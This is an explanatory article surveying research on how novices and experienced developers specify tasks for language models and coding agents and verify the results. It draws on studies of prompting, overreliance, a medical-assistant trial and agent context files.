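# How novices and experts instruct AI systems and check the results

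## What does it take to tell an AI system what to do and to know whether it did it?

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text, including computer code. People tell it what to do by typing a prompt, which is a request in ordinary language. Some systems built on these models are agents, which carry out many steps, such as editing files and running commands, in response to one instruction. Researchers in software engineering and in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, investigate how users give these instructions and check whether the results are right.

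Every user of an AI system has to tell it what to do and know whether it did it. Telling it what to do requires a specification, which is any statement of what the result must be like, whether in ordinary language, examples, tests or logic. Verification is any check of whether the output is correct and does what the user wanted. It depends on an oracle, the usual name for whatever a checker uses to determine what the right result would be, such as a known answer, a test or a person's judgment.

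### One request and its readings

An accountant who cannot write code might give an AI system a year of payment records and type, "flag every invoice over 10,000 that was paid twice within 30 days". A colleague would probably understand her, but the request leaves some questions open, and which invoices the system should flag depends on how they are answered, as three invented entries show.

| Payments in the records | Question the request leaves open |
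|---|---|
| Invoice 1042, for 12,000: paid in full on 1 March and again on 31 March | Does day 30 count? |
| Invoices 77 and 77-A from one supplier, each for 14,000: paid on 3 March and 10 March | Must the invoice number match, or is the same supplier and amount enough? |
| Invoice 310, for 18,000: paid in two halves, on 5 March and 20 March | Do partial payments count as paying twice? |

Each question has two answers, so the request has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. On these records, every reading gives a different list, ranging from an empty one to one with all three cases. It is easy to find more questions, such as whether the 10,000 includes tax or what to do if the supplier refunded the second payment, and each one doubles the number of readings again. A gap like this, which the system must fill by guessing, is called underspecification. The screen may not show that the system guessed.

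Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives a smaller example of the same problem. A user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A human developer works out which is meant from knowledge of the field and by talking to the user. A language model's choice, Lahiri argues, comes from statistical patterns in its training data, which contain nothing about this user's purpose. He adds that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Similarly, the accountant can't look up in a manual which of the eight readings she means, and she may not have chosen one yet.

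A system could ask her the question instead. In *Beyond Prompts* (2024), a study of eight people in four pairs, users worked on a task such as choosing a gift, once with the language model GPT-4 and once with a human assistant who could consult GPT-4. The human assistants asked for background, followed up on vague replies and checked whether the user was satisfied. GPT-4 mostly answered what the user had typed, often with a long list of options, and users picked out what they liked and rarely explained what was wrong with the rest. Because the study was small and newer models have long since replaced the one it used, it is best read as a description of what conversation normally adds to an instruction.

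### Three gulfs

Both jobs are older than language models. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes them as gulfs between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution separates the person's goals from the commands the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation separates what the machine displays from what the person needs to know to tell whether the goal is met. The paper gives the example of an operator who wants to control how fast water rises in a tank. If a meter shows only the current level, the operator has to watch it for a while and work out the rate. A display of the rate removes that work. For the accountant, a bare list of invoice numbers is like the level meter, and a list with both payment dates and the days between them is like the rate display.

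A designer can bridge a gulf by moving the machine's language closer to the way people think about the task, or the user can bridge it by learning the machine's language. Hutchins and colleagues warn against confusing the two. In their example, an expert in a text editor thinks "delete that word" and types the two-letter command automatically. The editor feels direct to that user, but the command is no closer to the thought than it was on the first day, and a newcomer still has to learn it.

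Language models shift some of the difficulty from operating a system to working out what to ask for. Donald Norman's model of how people use a device has seven stages: setting a goal, forming an intention, specifying the actions, carrying them out, perceiving what the system did, interpreting it, and comparing it with the goal. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, point out that designers mostly took forming an intention for granted, since a person who clicks "Bold" has already decided to have bold text. A chat box has few buttons and no command language to learn, so the gulf of execution narrows, but the user has to work out the intention in enough detail to write it down. "Write a toast for Taylor" yields something generic. A better prompt mentions the retirement party, the five-minute length, the wish for a humorous twist and the golf course, all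 of which the user has to think of before writing it.

Subramonyam and colleagues call this distance, from a first intention to a prompt that foresees what the model can do with it, the gulf of envisioning. They divide it into three gaps:

- The capability gap is not knowing how to set up the task so that the model can do it. The accountant may not know whether the system can compare a whole year of payments or needs them month by month.
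- The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the task, given that small changes of wording can change the output.
- The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect of the output. If she has never pictured what a correct list would contain, she has nothing to hold the system's list against.

The intentionality gap and the gulf of evaluation have different remedies. Clearer feedback from the system narrows the gulf of evaluation, but a clearer display of the flagged invoices will not help someone who has yet to decide whether instalments count, though it may prompt her to notice the question. Subramonyam and colleagues expect users who state only a goal to accept too much and to keep making small repairs to the first output when a different approach would serve them better. They derive this from theories of writing and problem solving, and from psychological work on how people cling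 to early ideas. They also grant that stating only a goal is often sensible, because a generic toast may be good enough.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core design problem, even though newer models have replaced the ones that prompted the idea. It calls for both interfaces that make models easier to guide and models that understand their users better.

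### Three kinds of expertise

How wide these gulfs are depends on the user, and the word "expert" is too broad because it can cover three different things. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject, here accounting. Programming expertise is the ability to write, read and debug code. AI-use experience is practice with AI tools, whatever the subject.

The accountant can know her field without having programming skill or AI-use experience. She knows that suppliers accept instalments and that a clerk may enter one bill under two numbers, so she can recognise a false alarm. If the system gives her the program it used, however, she cannot read the single character that determines whether it tests for "fewer than 30 days" or "30 days or fewer". A programmer would spot that character at once but might not know which version the finance department wants. If the accountant has worked with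 AI systems for a year, she may have learned to ask for a list of assumptions before the work starts, or to try the request on ten payments whose status she already knows. Her knowledge of accounting alone would not teach her to do this.

Research often blurs these differences. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) notes that studies of people programming with AI commonly measure expertise by asking participants how much programming they have done, and do not analyse different types of experience. By that measure the accountant is a novice, even though nobody else involved can say what counts as a duplicate payment. Subject knowledge is not always enough, however. In the fieldwork behind *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), subject experts helped set up a language model that grades another model's output. They had the knowledge the task required,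 but struggled to understand how the grading model was applying it, even after an introduction to the concepts.

A few studies measure the kinds of knowledge separately. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) asked 85 people to play a homeowner and find five ways to cut the energy bill with the help of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They sorted participants into four groups by self-rated knowledge of building energy and self-rated AI literacy, then compared the groups on 20 measures. Only the rate at which people identified appliances differed significantly, and AI literacy accounted for the difference. Jung and colleagues suggest that the model may have evened out the differences between people. The result supports that only weakly, because groups of about twenty people can easily miss a real but moderate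 effect. The one significant difference may also be due to chance, since 20 comparisons at the 5 per cent threshold would produce about one false positive even if the groups did not differ.

### Accepting and rejecting

Once the system has answered, the accountant can err through overreliance, which is accepting AI output that is wrong, or underreliance, which is rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Both words describe what a person does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust, by contrast, is a state of mind, and that people may rely on a system they hardly trust because they are short of time.

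In a hypothetical example, the system labels 100 pairs of payments as "duplicate" or "not duplicate", and the accountant accepts or overturns each label.

| | She accepts | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 72 | 8 (underreliance) | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 12 (overreliance) | 8 | 20 |

Her overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that she accepts, 12 / 20 = 60 per cent. Her underreliance rate is the share of right advice that she rejects, 8 / 80 = 10 per cent. Dividing the 12 by all 100 cases would give 12 per cent, but that figure falls whenever the system improves, even if she checks no more carefully. Accuracy is an even worse measure of her checking. With only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one makes it right, so she ends with 72 + 8 = 80 correct labels, the same number as if she had accepted everything unread.

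These rates still cannot tell persuasion from coincidence. If she would have made the same mistake on her own, the system did not mislead her. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them dealt with this by recording the person's own answer first, then showing the advice, then asking for a final answer. That allows two finer measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the formulas:

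- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose the accountant's first answer was wrong on 25 of the 80 pairs with right advice, and she switched to the right answer on 18 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 18 / 25 = 72 per cent. Her first answer was right on 10 of the 20 pairs with wrong advice, and she kept it on 7, so her relative self-reliance is 70 per cent. So only 3 of her 12 wrong acceptances replaced a correct answer; in the other 9, she had already made the same mistake as the system. A warning to trust her own judgment might have prevented the 3, but she would have needed new evidence, such as the bank statement, to correct the 9.

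Most measured rates have two limits. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, so we can learn little from the rates about professionals, such as accountants, doing their own work. The method is also designed for one piece of advice followed by one decision. Ibrahim and colleagues object that exchanges with a language model seldom work that way, because an answer can be partly right, a user can keep one paragraph and drop the next, and an early suggestion can influence everything the user asks afterwards. They propose tracking how much of an output users keep in their final version, and planting known errors to see who catches them.

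### From a sentence to a formula

How much a user must foresee, and how much she can check, also depends on the form in which she states the request. The main forms run roughly from loose to exact:

- Free text: she types the sentence and sends it.
- Examples: she marks some pairs of payments as duplicates and others as not, and the system works out a rule.
- Forms and controls: she fills in an amount and a number of days, and ticks a box for partial payments.
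- Written plans: she reads and corrects a list of the intended steps before the system carries them out.
- Tests: she fixes the right answer for particular cases, such as "invoice 1042 must be on the list", and a machine checks each one.
- Formal specification: she, or someone for her, states the rule in a language with exact rules of meaning, which a machine can check.

Lahiri describes a trade-off at the exact end of this range. Tests take little effort but cover only the cases that someone thought of. A proof against a formal specification covers every possible input, but it requires a richer specification and heavier tools, and whether ordinary users can write or even read such a specification is a separate question. A formula can also be exact and still wrong, for example if it excludes day 30 when the accountant meant to include it. With a form, she sees a tick box about partial payments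 only because a designer thought of the question beforehand. Hutchins and colleagues saw the same trade-off in every specialised interface language, which makes what it covers easy and much of the rest awkward or impossible.

People have long disputed whether ordinary language belongs in this range at all. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought it did not. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he answered colleagues who hoped to make computers easier to use by letting people instruct them in their native tongues. They assumed that if the machine did more of the work, the person would do less. Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is also work, so a badly chosen interface can increase the work on both sides. He drew on the history of mathematics, which in his telling stalled while it was verbal and advanced once Vieta, Descartes,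 Leibniz and Boole had given it symbols. On his account, the few simple rules of formal notation exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in prose, and the ease of ordinary language is largely the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

End-user programming was the hope that people who are not programmers would make their own programs. It first rested more on the spreadsheet than on instructions written in English. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1984 article in which Alan Kay claimed that spreadsheets hinted at new styles of programming that would make writing instructions as text obsolete. A spreadsheet continually shows its values as the user changes them. In the systems Hutchins and colleagues had in mind, a user needed expertise in the task but very little knowledge of computing, which fits an accountant using a spreadsheet.

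With language models, people can now pursue that hope in natural language, the medium Dijkstra distrusted. In vibe coding, as Lahiri describes it, people tell an AI system what software they want and accept the code with little or no review. Dijkstra suspected that machines instructed in natural language would be as hard to build as to use. They have since been built, but his point about use has held up better. He counted it as progress that high-level programming languages produced error messages for many silly mistakes that had led to wrong answers in machine code. The accountant can face the older problem again, because her sentence has eight readings, and a system that picks the wrong one without asking returns a list and no error message.

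## How do people without technical training write instructions, and what goes wrong?

People who cannot program can now set up a chatbot by describing in ordinary language how it should behave. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave people who were not AI experts a prototype tool for this. The tool let users develop and evaluate a prompt systematically before settling on it, but the participants mostly worked opportunistically, trying one change and then another.

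Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues describe two barriers. Participants generalised too readily, and they brought expectations from instructing other people. *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study, reporting that participants drew conclusions from single observations and relied on instructions when they could have given examples. It also cites later work in which novices greeted the model, thanked it and explained their motives to it. Politeness does little harm, but it is more harmful to expect the model to fill in whatever a colleague would know, or to trust a prompt because it worked once, since a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time.

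The study dates from the era of GPT-3, whose output could change sharply when a user reworded a prompt without changing its meaning. Its findings are therefore dated, but they raised a question that later experiments could test: do novices fail because they choose the wrong words or because they leave things out?

### Describing a program in words

Failures are easy to count in small programs, because each program either passes its tests or fails. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) asked 120 students at three American institutions to get working programs from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Every student had completed one introductory programming course, and each tried eight of 48 problems typical of such a course.

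Nguyen and colleagues wanted to study only how students write and edit prompts. They showed each problem as a few inputs with their correct outputs, so students had no written task to copy. They also tested the code automatically, partly because the participants in the chatbot study had avoided systematic testing. After each attempt, students saw the code and the test results and could edit their description or move on.

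Even with the checking done for them, students solved only 57 per cent of their problems, and 24 per cent of individual attempts succeeded. One student solved a problem after 32 attempts, and another gave up after 26. Even a little extra programming experience helped. Nguyen and colleagues ran the prompts repeatedly through a second model. Prompts by students who had programmed only in the course produced working code 17 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those by students with other programming experience. Growing up with English made no reliable difference, although all the students attended selective institutions that require fluency in it.

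The students most often complained that the model did not understand them. When asked how it worked, 46 guessed that it looked for keywords, and some of them thought it used the keywords to fetch code from a kind of dictionary. If that were true, a better keyword would fix a failed prompt. The model's behaviour did little to correct this theory. Of the 120 students, 72 at some point edited a prompt and got the same program back, while others resubmitted a prompt unchanged and got a different program.

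Feldman and Anderson (2024), in *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, repeated the experiment using the same model with 67 undergraduates who had no programming experience. They gave each student four problems. The comparison below covers only the kinds of problem that both groups attempted.

| | Students after one course | Non-programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of four | 2.6 | 1.4 |
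| Attempts per problem | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Chance that a prompt works when run again | 26% | 9% |
| The same chance, for prompts that had succeeded | 62% | 42% |

The last row shows why a single success is weak evidence. On average, a non-programmer's prompt that had just passed every test failed more often than it worked when it was run again. Part of that drop may come from the switch of model, because Feldman and Anderson also used the second model for the repeated runs. All the non-programmers had heard of GPT-3 or ChatGPT, but even the best participant's prompts worked only 29 per cent of the time.

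However, non-programmers did better on one problem, which asked for the number of "&" characters in a list of short strings. Their prompts worked 94 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for the students who had taken a programming course. Most non-programmers just asked the model to count the ampersands. That everyday sentence contained all the information the task needed, and a programming course seems to have added nothing useful.

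### Wrong words or missing information

Of the 67 non-programmers, 28 said that wording had been a problem. If novices fail because of their wording, a glossary would help. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation against the alternative, that novices omit information the model needs, using 1,749 prompts that 80 students had written in the experiment on beginning programmers.

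To test wording, they marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as lists, loops and returning a value, and swapped in other terms that students commonly use. For example, they changed "integers" to "whole numbers" and left the rest of the prompt the same. They ran each version 200 times on two sizes of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and compared how often the code passed. Most effects were small, and replacing students' non-standard terms with the proper ones did not reliably improve the pass rate.

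Some wrong words did lower the success rate, such as calling a list a "set", probably because a set is a different type of data in the programming language Python. Writing "print" instead of "return" also lowered it, since printing a value shows it on the screen, while returning it hands it back to the rest of the program. The non-programmers had complained that they could not see why ordinary synonyms were not interchangeable. Such word choices may cause them more trouble than they caused the students whose prompts Lucchetti and colleagues tested, all of whom had taken a course.

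To test the role of information in students' prompts, experienced teachers listed the facts that a description of each problem should contain, usually three to six, and tracked how students added or dropped them over 303 series of attempts. One problem asks for the total of a grocery bill with tax. A student told the model to multiply the second and third items in each entry, add the results and multiply the sum by one plus the tax rate. For one test list, this gave 15.4401 instead of the expected 15.44, so the code failed. The student added that the result should have two decimal places, and the next program passed.

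Another student never solved the problem. The first prompt left out the rounding, the second was a trivial rewrite, and the third elaborated on the structure of the list, which the student had already described well. In the fourth, the student added a different missing fact, then gave up without ever mentioning the rounding. Students often got stuck in loops like this, returning to a failure they had already seen. Those who did had a 30 per cent chance of eventually solving the problem, compared with 72 per cent for those who did not. Three quarters of the edits in these loops only reworded the prompt or changed its level of detail. Of the 44 series of prompts that broke out of a loop, 33 did so after the student added a fact or gave more detail about one.

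Final prompts that contained every listed fact succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for those missing at least one. The gap is large, but it slightly overstates how much the facts matter, because Lucchetti and colleagues drew up the lists partly by looking at what successful prompts contained. Students who included every fact may also have written more clearly in other ways. Incomplete prompts still succeeded fairly often, partly because some spelled out the answers to the tests and some function names gave away the missing fact.

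The experiment's set-up also made omissions more likely. Students could see the examples, but the platform sent the model only the students' descriptions and the function's name and inputs. Outside the experiment, a student could have pasted in the examples and let the model work out the rounding. The accountant looking for duplicate payments could likewise paste in three labelled invoices, if she realized that the model didn't already have them.

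### Asking for help with office software

Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, watched 16 people without AI expertise use GPT-4 to get help with PowerPoint and Excel. The multi-step tasks included building an animated project timeline and predicting sales from income with a regression. Each person used two assistants, one that resembled ordinary ChatGPT and another that searched the software's manual for relevant passages and suggested how to improve each prompt.

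Ten of the 16 people began with the kind of prompt they would type into a search engine, such as "how to animate in Microsoft PowerPoint". Four pasted in the whole task. Eleven did not know the software's names for what they wanted, and one tried "flip" and "move" without knowing whether those were the right words. Only two broke a task into steps and asked about each in turn, and they got the answers they needed. Only five people used the suggestions for better prompts, while about half were confident that they already knew how to write a prompt.

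No participant finished a task. The researchers rated the advice from the assistant with the manual as more accurate, both for PowerPoint (64 per cent against 38) and for Excel (66 against 45). Participants also completed somewhat more of each task with it, but the difference was not statistically significant in this small sample. The tasks were also hard to complete in sessions of about an hour.

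Better advice helped less than it might have because people still had to work out where to click. They struggled to find the menus it mentioned and asked for pictures showing where to look. When the ordinary assistant invented a "zigzag" animation option, the participant searched the menus for it and wondered why she had to find it herself. Information can get lost both when users describe a problem and when they apply the answer.

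### Members of the public with a medical problem

The largest of these experiments measured both losses. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that might explain each one.

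Participants read a scenario as if it had happened to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all current in 2024). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

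| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

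The control group did better than the model users at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users had succeeded, for example, that would correspond to about 47 per cent of the control group. The groups did not differ reliably in choosing a course of action. Across all groups, 43 per cent of those choices were right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

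The first three rows of the table show where information was lost. About a quarter of the cases drop out between the first row and the second, because the model received a participant's account instead of the doctors' text. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

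The models also contributed to the loss. In two of the 30 conversations, the model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user provided more details. In two others, it gave too much weight to a minor term in the user's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". Elsewhere in the trial, two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

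The second loss is larger. A relevant condition came up in roughly two thirds or more of conversations, but participants included one in their final answer in only about a third. The models suggested 2.2 possible conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39 per cent were correct, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. They had no medical training to help them choose, and the conversations evidently gave them little other help.

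The comparison with the model alone makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because the doctors who wrote the scenarios knew which details mattered and a patient usually doesn't. But real patients can feel their symptoms and can answer questions about them that no scenario covers. The comparison with the control group avoids this problem because everyone read the same text, and its result is more worrying.

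The two usual shortcuts for testing a medical chatbot, exam questions and simulated patients, would both have missed the failure. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about conditions where the people using them scored below 20 per cent. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of cases, nearly twice as often as real people did. The simulated patients' scores on a scenario also did not predict how real people would do on it.

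### What training changes

If novices fail mainly by leaving things out, practice in stating requirements should help them more than advice on phrasing. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* by randomly assigning 30 people new to prompting either to practise writing requirements or to receive conventional training in prompt techniques.

In the tests before and after training, participants saw examples of the behaviour of an application, such as a travel adviser or a customised game of noughts and crosses, and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. Half of the score was the share of the application's requirements that the prompt stated correctly. The other half was the share of the desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

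Learners practiced on a version of the game Tetris and an email proofreader. A tutoring chatbot gave hints about anything they had missed or got wrong, such as a board with its rows and columns swapped. Once a learner had stated a requirement correctly, the system revealed an expert's wording of it. If a requirement was wrong or vague, the system could also build a flawed game by following it literally or deliberately misreading it. For example, "Use keys to move pieces" doesn't specify which keys to use or how far the pieces should move. The learner could then see on the screen the fault that the gap in the instruction had caused.

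The group that practised requirements gained 20 per cent, and the conventionally trained group gained 1 per cent. Because participants were randomly assigned, the difference is good evidence that the content of the training mattered. It does not show that the trainees became better at every part of the job, because the first half of the score measured exactly what the requirements group had practised, and the examples already contained the requirements that participants had to find. Participants learned to describe behaviour they could see, but the accountant must first decide what she wants.

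Training in prompting techniques also had mixed results among professional writers. In April 2024, Bashardoust and colleagues gave 29 science journalists a two-hour workshop on how to include examples in a prompt, ask a model to reason in steps and refine a prompt over several rounds. Before and after the workshop, each journalist used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn the summary of a medical paper into a social media post of at most 280 characters.

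After the workshop, the journalists rated their own expertise with the tool higher and its helpfulness lower. Whether subject experts rated the posts higher depended on how difficult the paper was, and lay readers rated them higher on some qualities but not others. The journalists may have learned to see the tool's limits, but the study had no untrained group, so practice, fatigue or the wish to have learned something could also have changed the ratings. The participants were also already skilled at the task, which had an obvious form and a short source text, so there was less room for a better prompt to help.

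### What stronger models fix

Ma and colleagues divide a prompt into two parts. One part is fluent phrasing, a clear layout and tricks such as telling the model to play a role or think step by step. Software can add these automatically, and which ones help varies by model. The other part describes what the particular user wants, such as a travel adviser that opens every answer with a one-line summary. When they ran participants' prompts through a popular prompt-rewriting tool, the prompts improved, but those from untrained participants were still not as good as those from trained participants.

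They also replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini, a more advanced reasoning model. Its output followed the stated requirements more closely, so writing a requirement down became more useful and was still necessary. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments of what a better model changes, but it comes from prompts that people wrote for an older model. People who work with a stronger model from the start might write differently. Participants in all the studies above used models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates should not be read as rates for today's systems. Bean and colleagues similarly say of their own trial that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but that it is unclear whether the people using them will do better.

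Phrasing has lost some of its importance, but it still matters. The word swaps on Llama 3.1 had small effects on code. *How to Ask the AI*, an August 2026 survey of the field, still warns that a slight rewording can change a model's output and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different attempts. It also recommends more detailed specifications. The survey reports earlier findings and adds no new trial with users.

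Users also have to mention less as models get stronger. Nobody needs to explain grammar rules when asking a model to correct an email, and Ma and colleagues expect more tasks to become like this as models improve. But a stronger model still needs the facts of a user's case, such as how the accountant's department treats instalments or whether the man at the cinema also has a stiff neck. It has to find them in the records or get them from the user, for example by asking. Seven people in the Oxford sample supplied missing symptoms later, some of them because the model had asked.

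## How do experienced developers instruct coding agents?

Like a novice, a professional developer has to tell an AI system things it cannot otherwise know. A wrong guess matters more with a coding agent, which can build it into many files before anyone looks. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) examined how professionals deal with this. They watched 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of professional experience each work on their own tasks for 45 minutes, then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 developers found through GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study ran from August to October 2025, when people were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

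### Long plans, short steps

Eleven of the 13 developers were adding new features, and all eleven kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two corrected a plan the agent had drafted, and one wrote a plan and asked the agent to polish it. The developers differed widely in how much they wrote, but most gave the agent only a step or two at a time.

| For each of the 13 developers | Lowest | Median | Highest |
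|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the longest prompt or plan | 43 | 189 | 917 |
| Steps in the largest prompt or plan | 2 | 4 | 71 |
| Average steps the agent carried out per prompt | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Two developers made plans of 70 and 71 steps with an agent's help, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at once.

One developer wanted users of a labelling tool to be able to score an annotation from 1 to 4. In his prompt, he described which keys the user would press, where the score should appear, what the program should save and which part of the screen to ignore for now. He then listed the steps, named the data types and the function to change, and told the agent to do only the first step. He could supply these facts because he knew the code, whereas the students in the earlier experiments often failed because they had left out a single fact. In the survey, 65 of the 99 respondents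 described their existing expertise as critical to using agents well.

The study's title somewhat overstates what its data show. Three of the 13 developers, who were working on unfamiliar tasks, came close to vibe coding. They let the agent lead the programming and did not necessarily read its code, although they watched its decisions closely and two refused software packages it tried to install. One survey respondent said that a prototype of about 2,000 lines could be vibe coded efficiently. The survey went to people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6 per cent replied, so it probably overrepresents enthusiasts.

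### Which tasks developers hand over

Huang and colleagues counted how many survey respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each kind of task. The answers were free text, so most respondents did not mention most tasks.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or straightforward tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Standard code that most programs need | 25 | 0 |
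| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning, such as the design of a whole system | 13 | 23 |
| Producing code that needs no changes or checks | 5 | 23 |
| Working with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic and tasks that need domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Vague or open-ended tasks | 0 | 7 |

Business logic means the rules that follow from how an organisation works, such as whether two instalments count as a duplicate payment. Respondents trusted agents to carry out decisions much more than to make them. They disagreed most about planning. Some refused to involve agents in it at all, while others had an agent challenge their ideas but made the decisions themselves.

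These judgments go out of date quickly. One respondent said that developers had needed to break tasks into small pieces a few months earlier, but that newer models handled larger tasks surprisingly well. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compares blog posts by four prominent early adopters from 2025 with a survey of developers in 2026. The early adopters all settled the purpose, constraints and criteria for success before handing over any work, and they made the overall design decisions themselves. By 2026 agents were much more involved in the work, but people were still accountable for it. Ververs and colleagues describe their survey as exploratory and do not claim it represents developers in general.

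Developers can instruct an agent well and still not understand the result. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, observed ten experienced developers using an agent on code they had not seen before. One developer's solution passed most of the tests, but the developer could not explain it.

### Experienced people who do vibe code

Some skilled programmers work more loosely. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) studied YouTube and Twitch videos in which people recorded themselves programming with AI. These programmers mixed vague requests with precise technical ones. They skimmed the code, ran the program to see whether it worked, and edited by hand when prompting didn't work.

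Four of the developers whom Huang and colleagues watched also revised the agent's code by hand, one of them to avoid explaining everything again later. The two groups differ more in when they make decisions. The planners settle as much as they can before the agent starts, while the vibe coders work out what they want by looking at what the agent produces. Deciding after seeing the result makes sense when mistakes do little harm, and several of the videos show people building a game or a small application from scratch. It is riskier in a payment system, where a wrong rule may look fine on the screen. Both methods depend on programming expertise, because someone who cannot read code cannot take over when prompting fails.

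### Plans that the agent drafts

Developers who want to catch an agent's wrong guess early often ask for a plan before code. The agent reads the relevant files and lists the proposed steps. The developer corrects the list, tells the agent to carry out one or a few steps, and checks the result before continuing. Some developers save the plan in a file so that they and the agent can return to it in a later session.

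Suppose a developer is building the duplicate-payment check for the accountant, and the agent's plan is to match payments by invoice number. The developer can see that this would miss invoices 77 and 77-A, and can ask the accountant about them before the agent writes any code. The choice would be harder to notice in the finished program, where it might be one line among several hundred.

An agent can also draft a bad plan. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, six respondents considered agents suitable for planning a single feature and three did not.

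### Standing instructions in a context file

A plan covers one task, so developers put instructions that apply to every task in a context file, which the agent reads when it starts work. The file might give the command that runs the tests, describe the parts of the project and forbid certain changes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looks for a file named CLAUDE.md. According to *Cortex* (2026), recent versions read AGENTS.md, which other agents also use, if the project has no CLAUDE.md. Organisations, individual users and subfolders can also have their own files. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises putting any instruction that must always be followed into a permission rule or an automatic script instead, since an agent may not follow everything it reads.

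More than 60,000 public projects contain context files, and the companies that make agents recommend them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. The researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written a context file, and added 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a standard test set whose projects had none. Four agents attempted the tasks without a context file and with one generated by an AI model. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files. An attempt succeeded if the code passed every test.

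| Compared with no context file | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file, 300 standard tasks | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated file, 138 tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Developers' own file, 138 tasks | +2.4% | +19% |

None of the three changes in success is statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The agents did respond to the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing software packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. Descriptions of the project's layout did not speed up their search for the files they needed to change.

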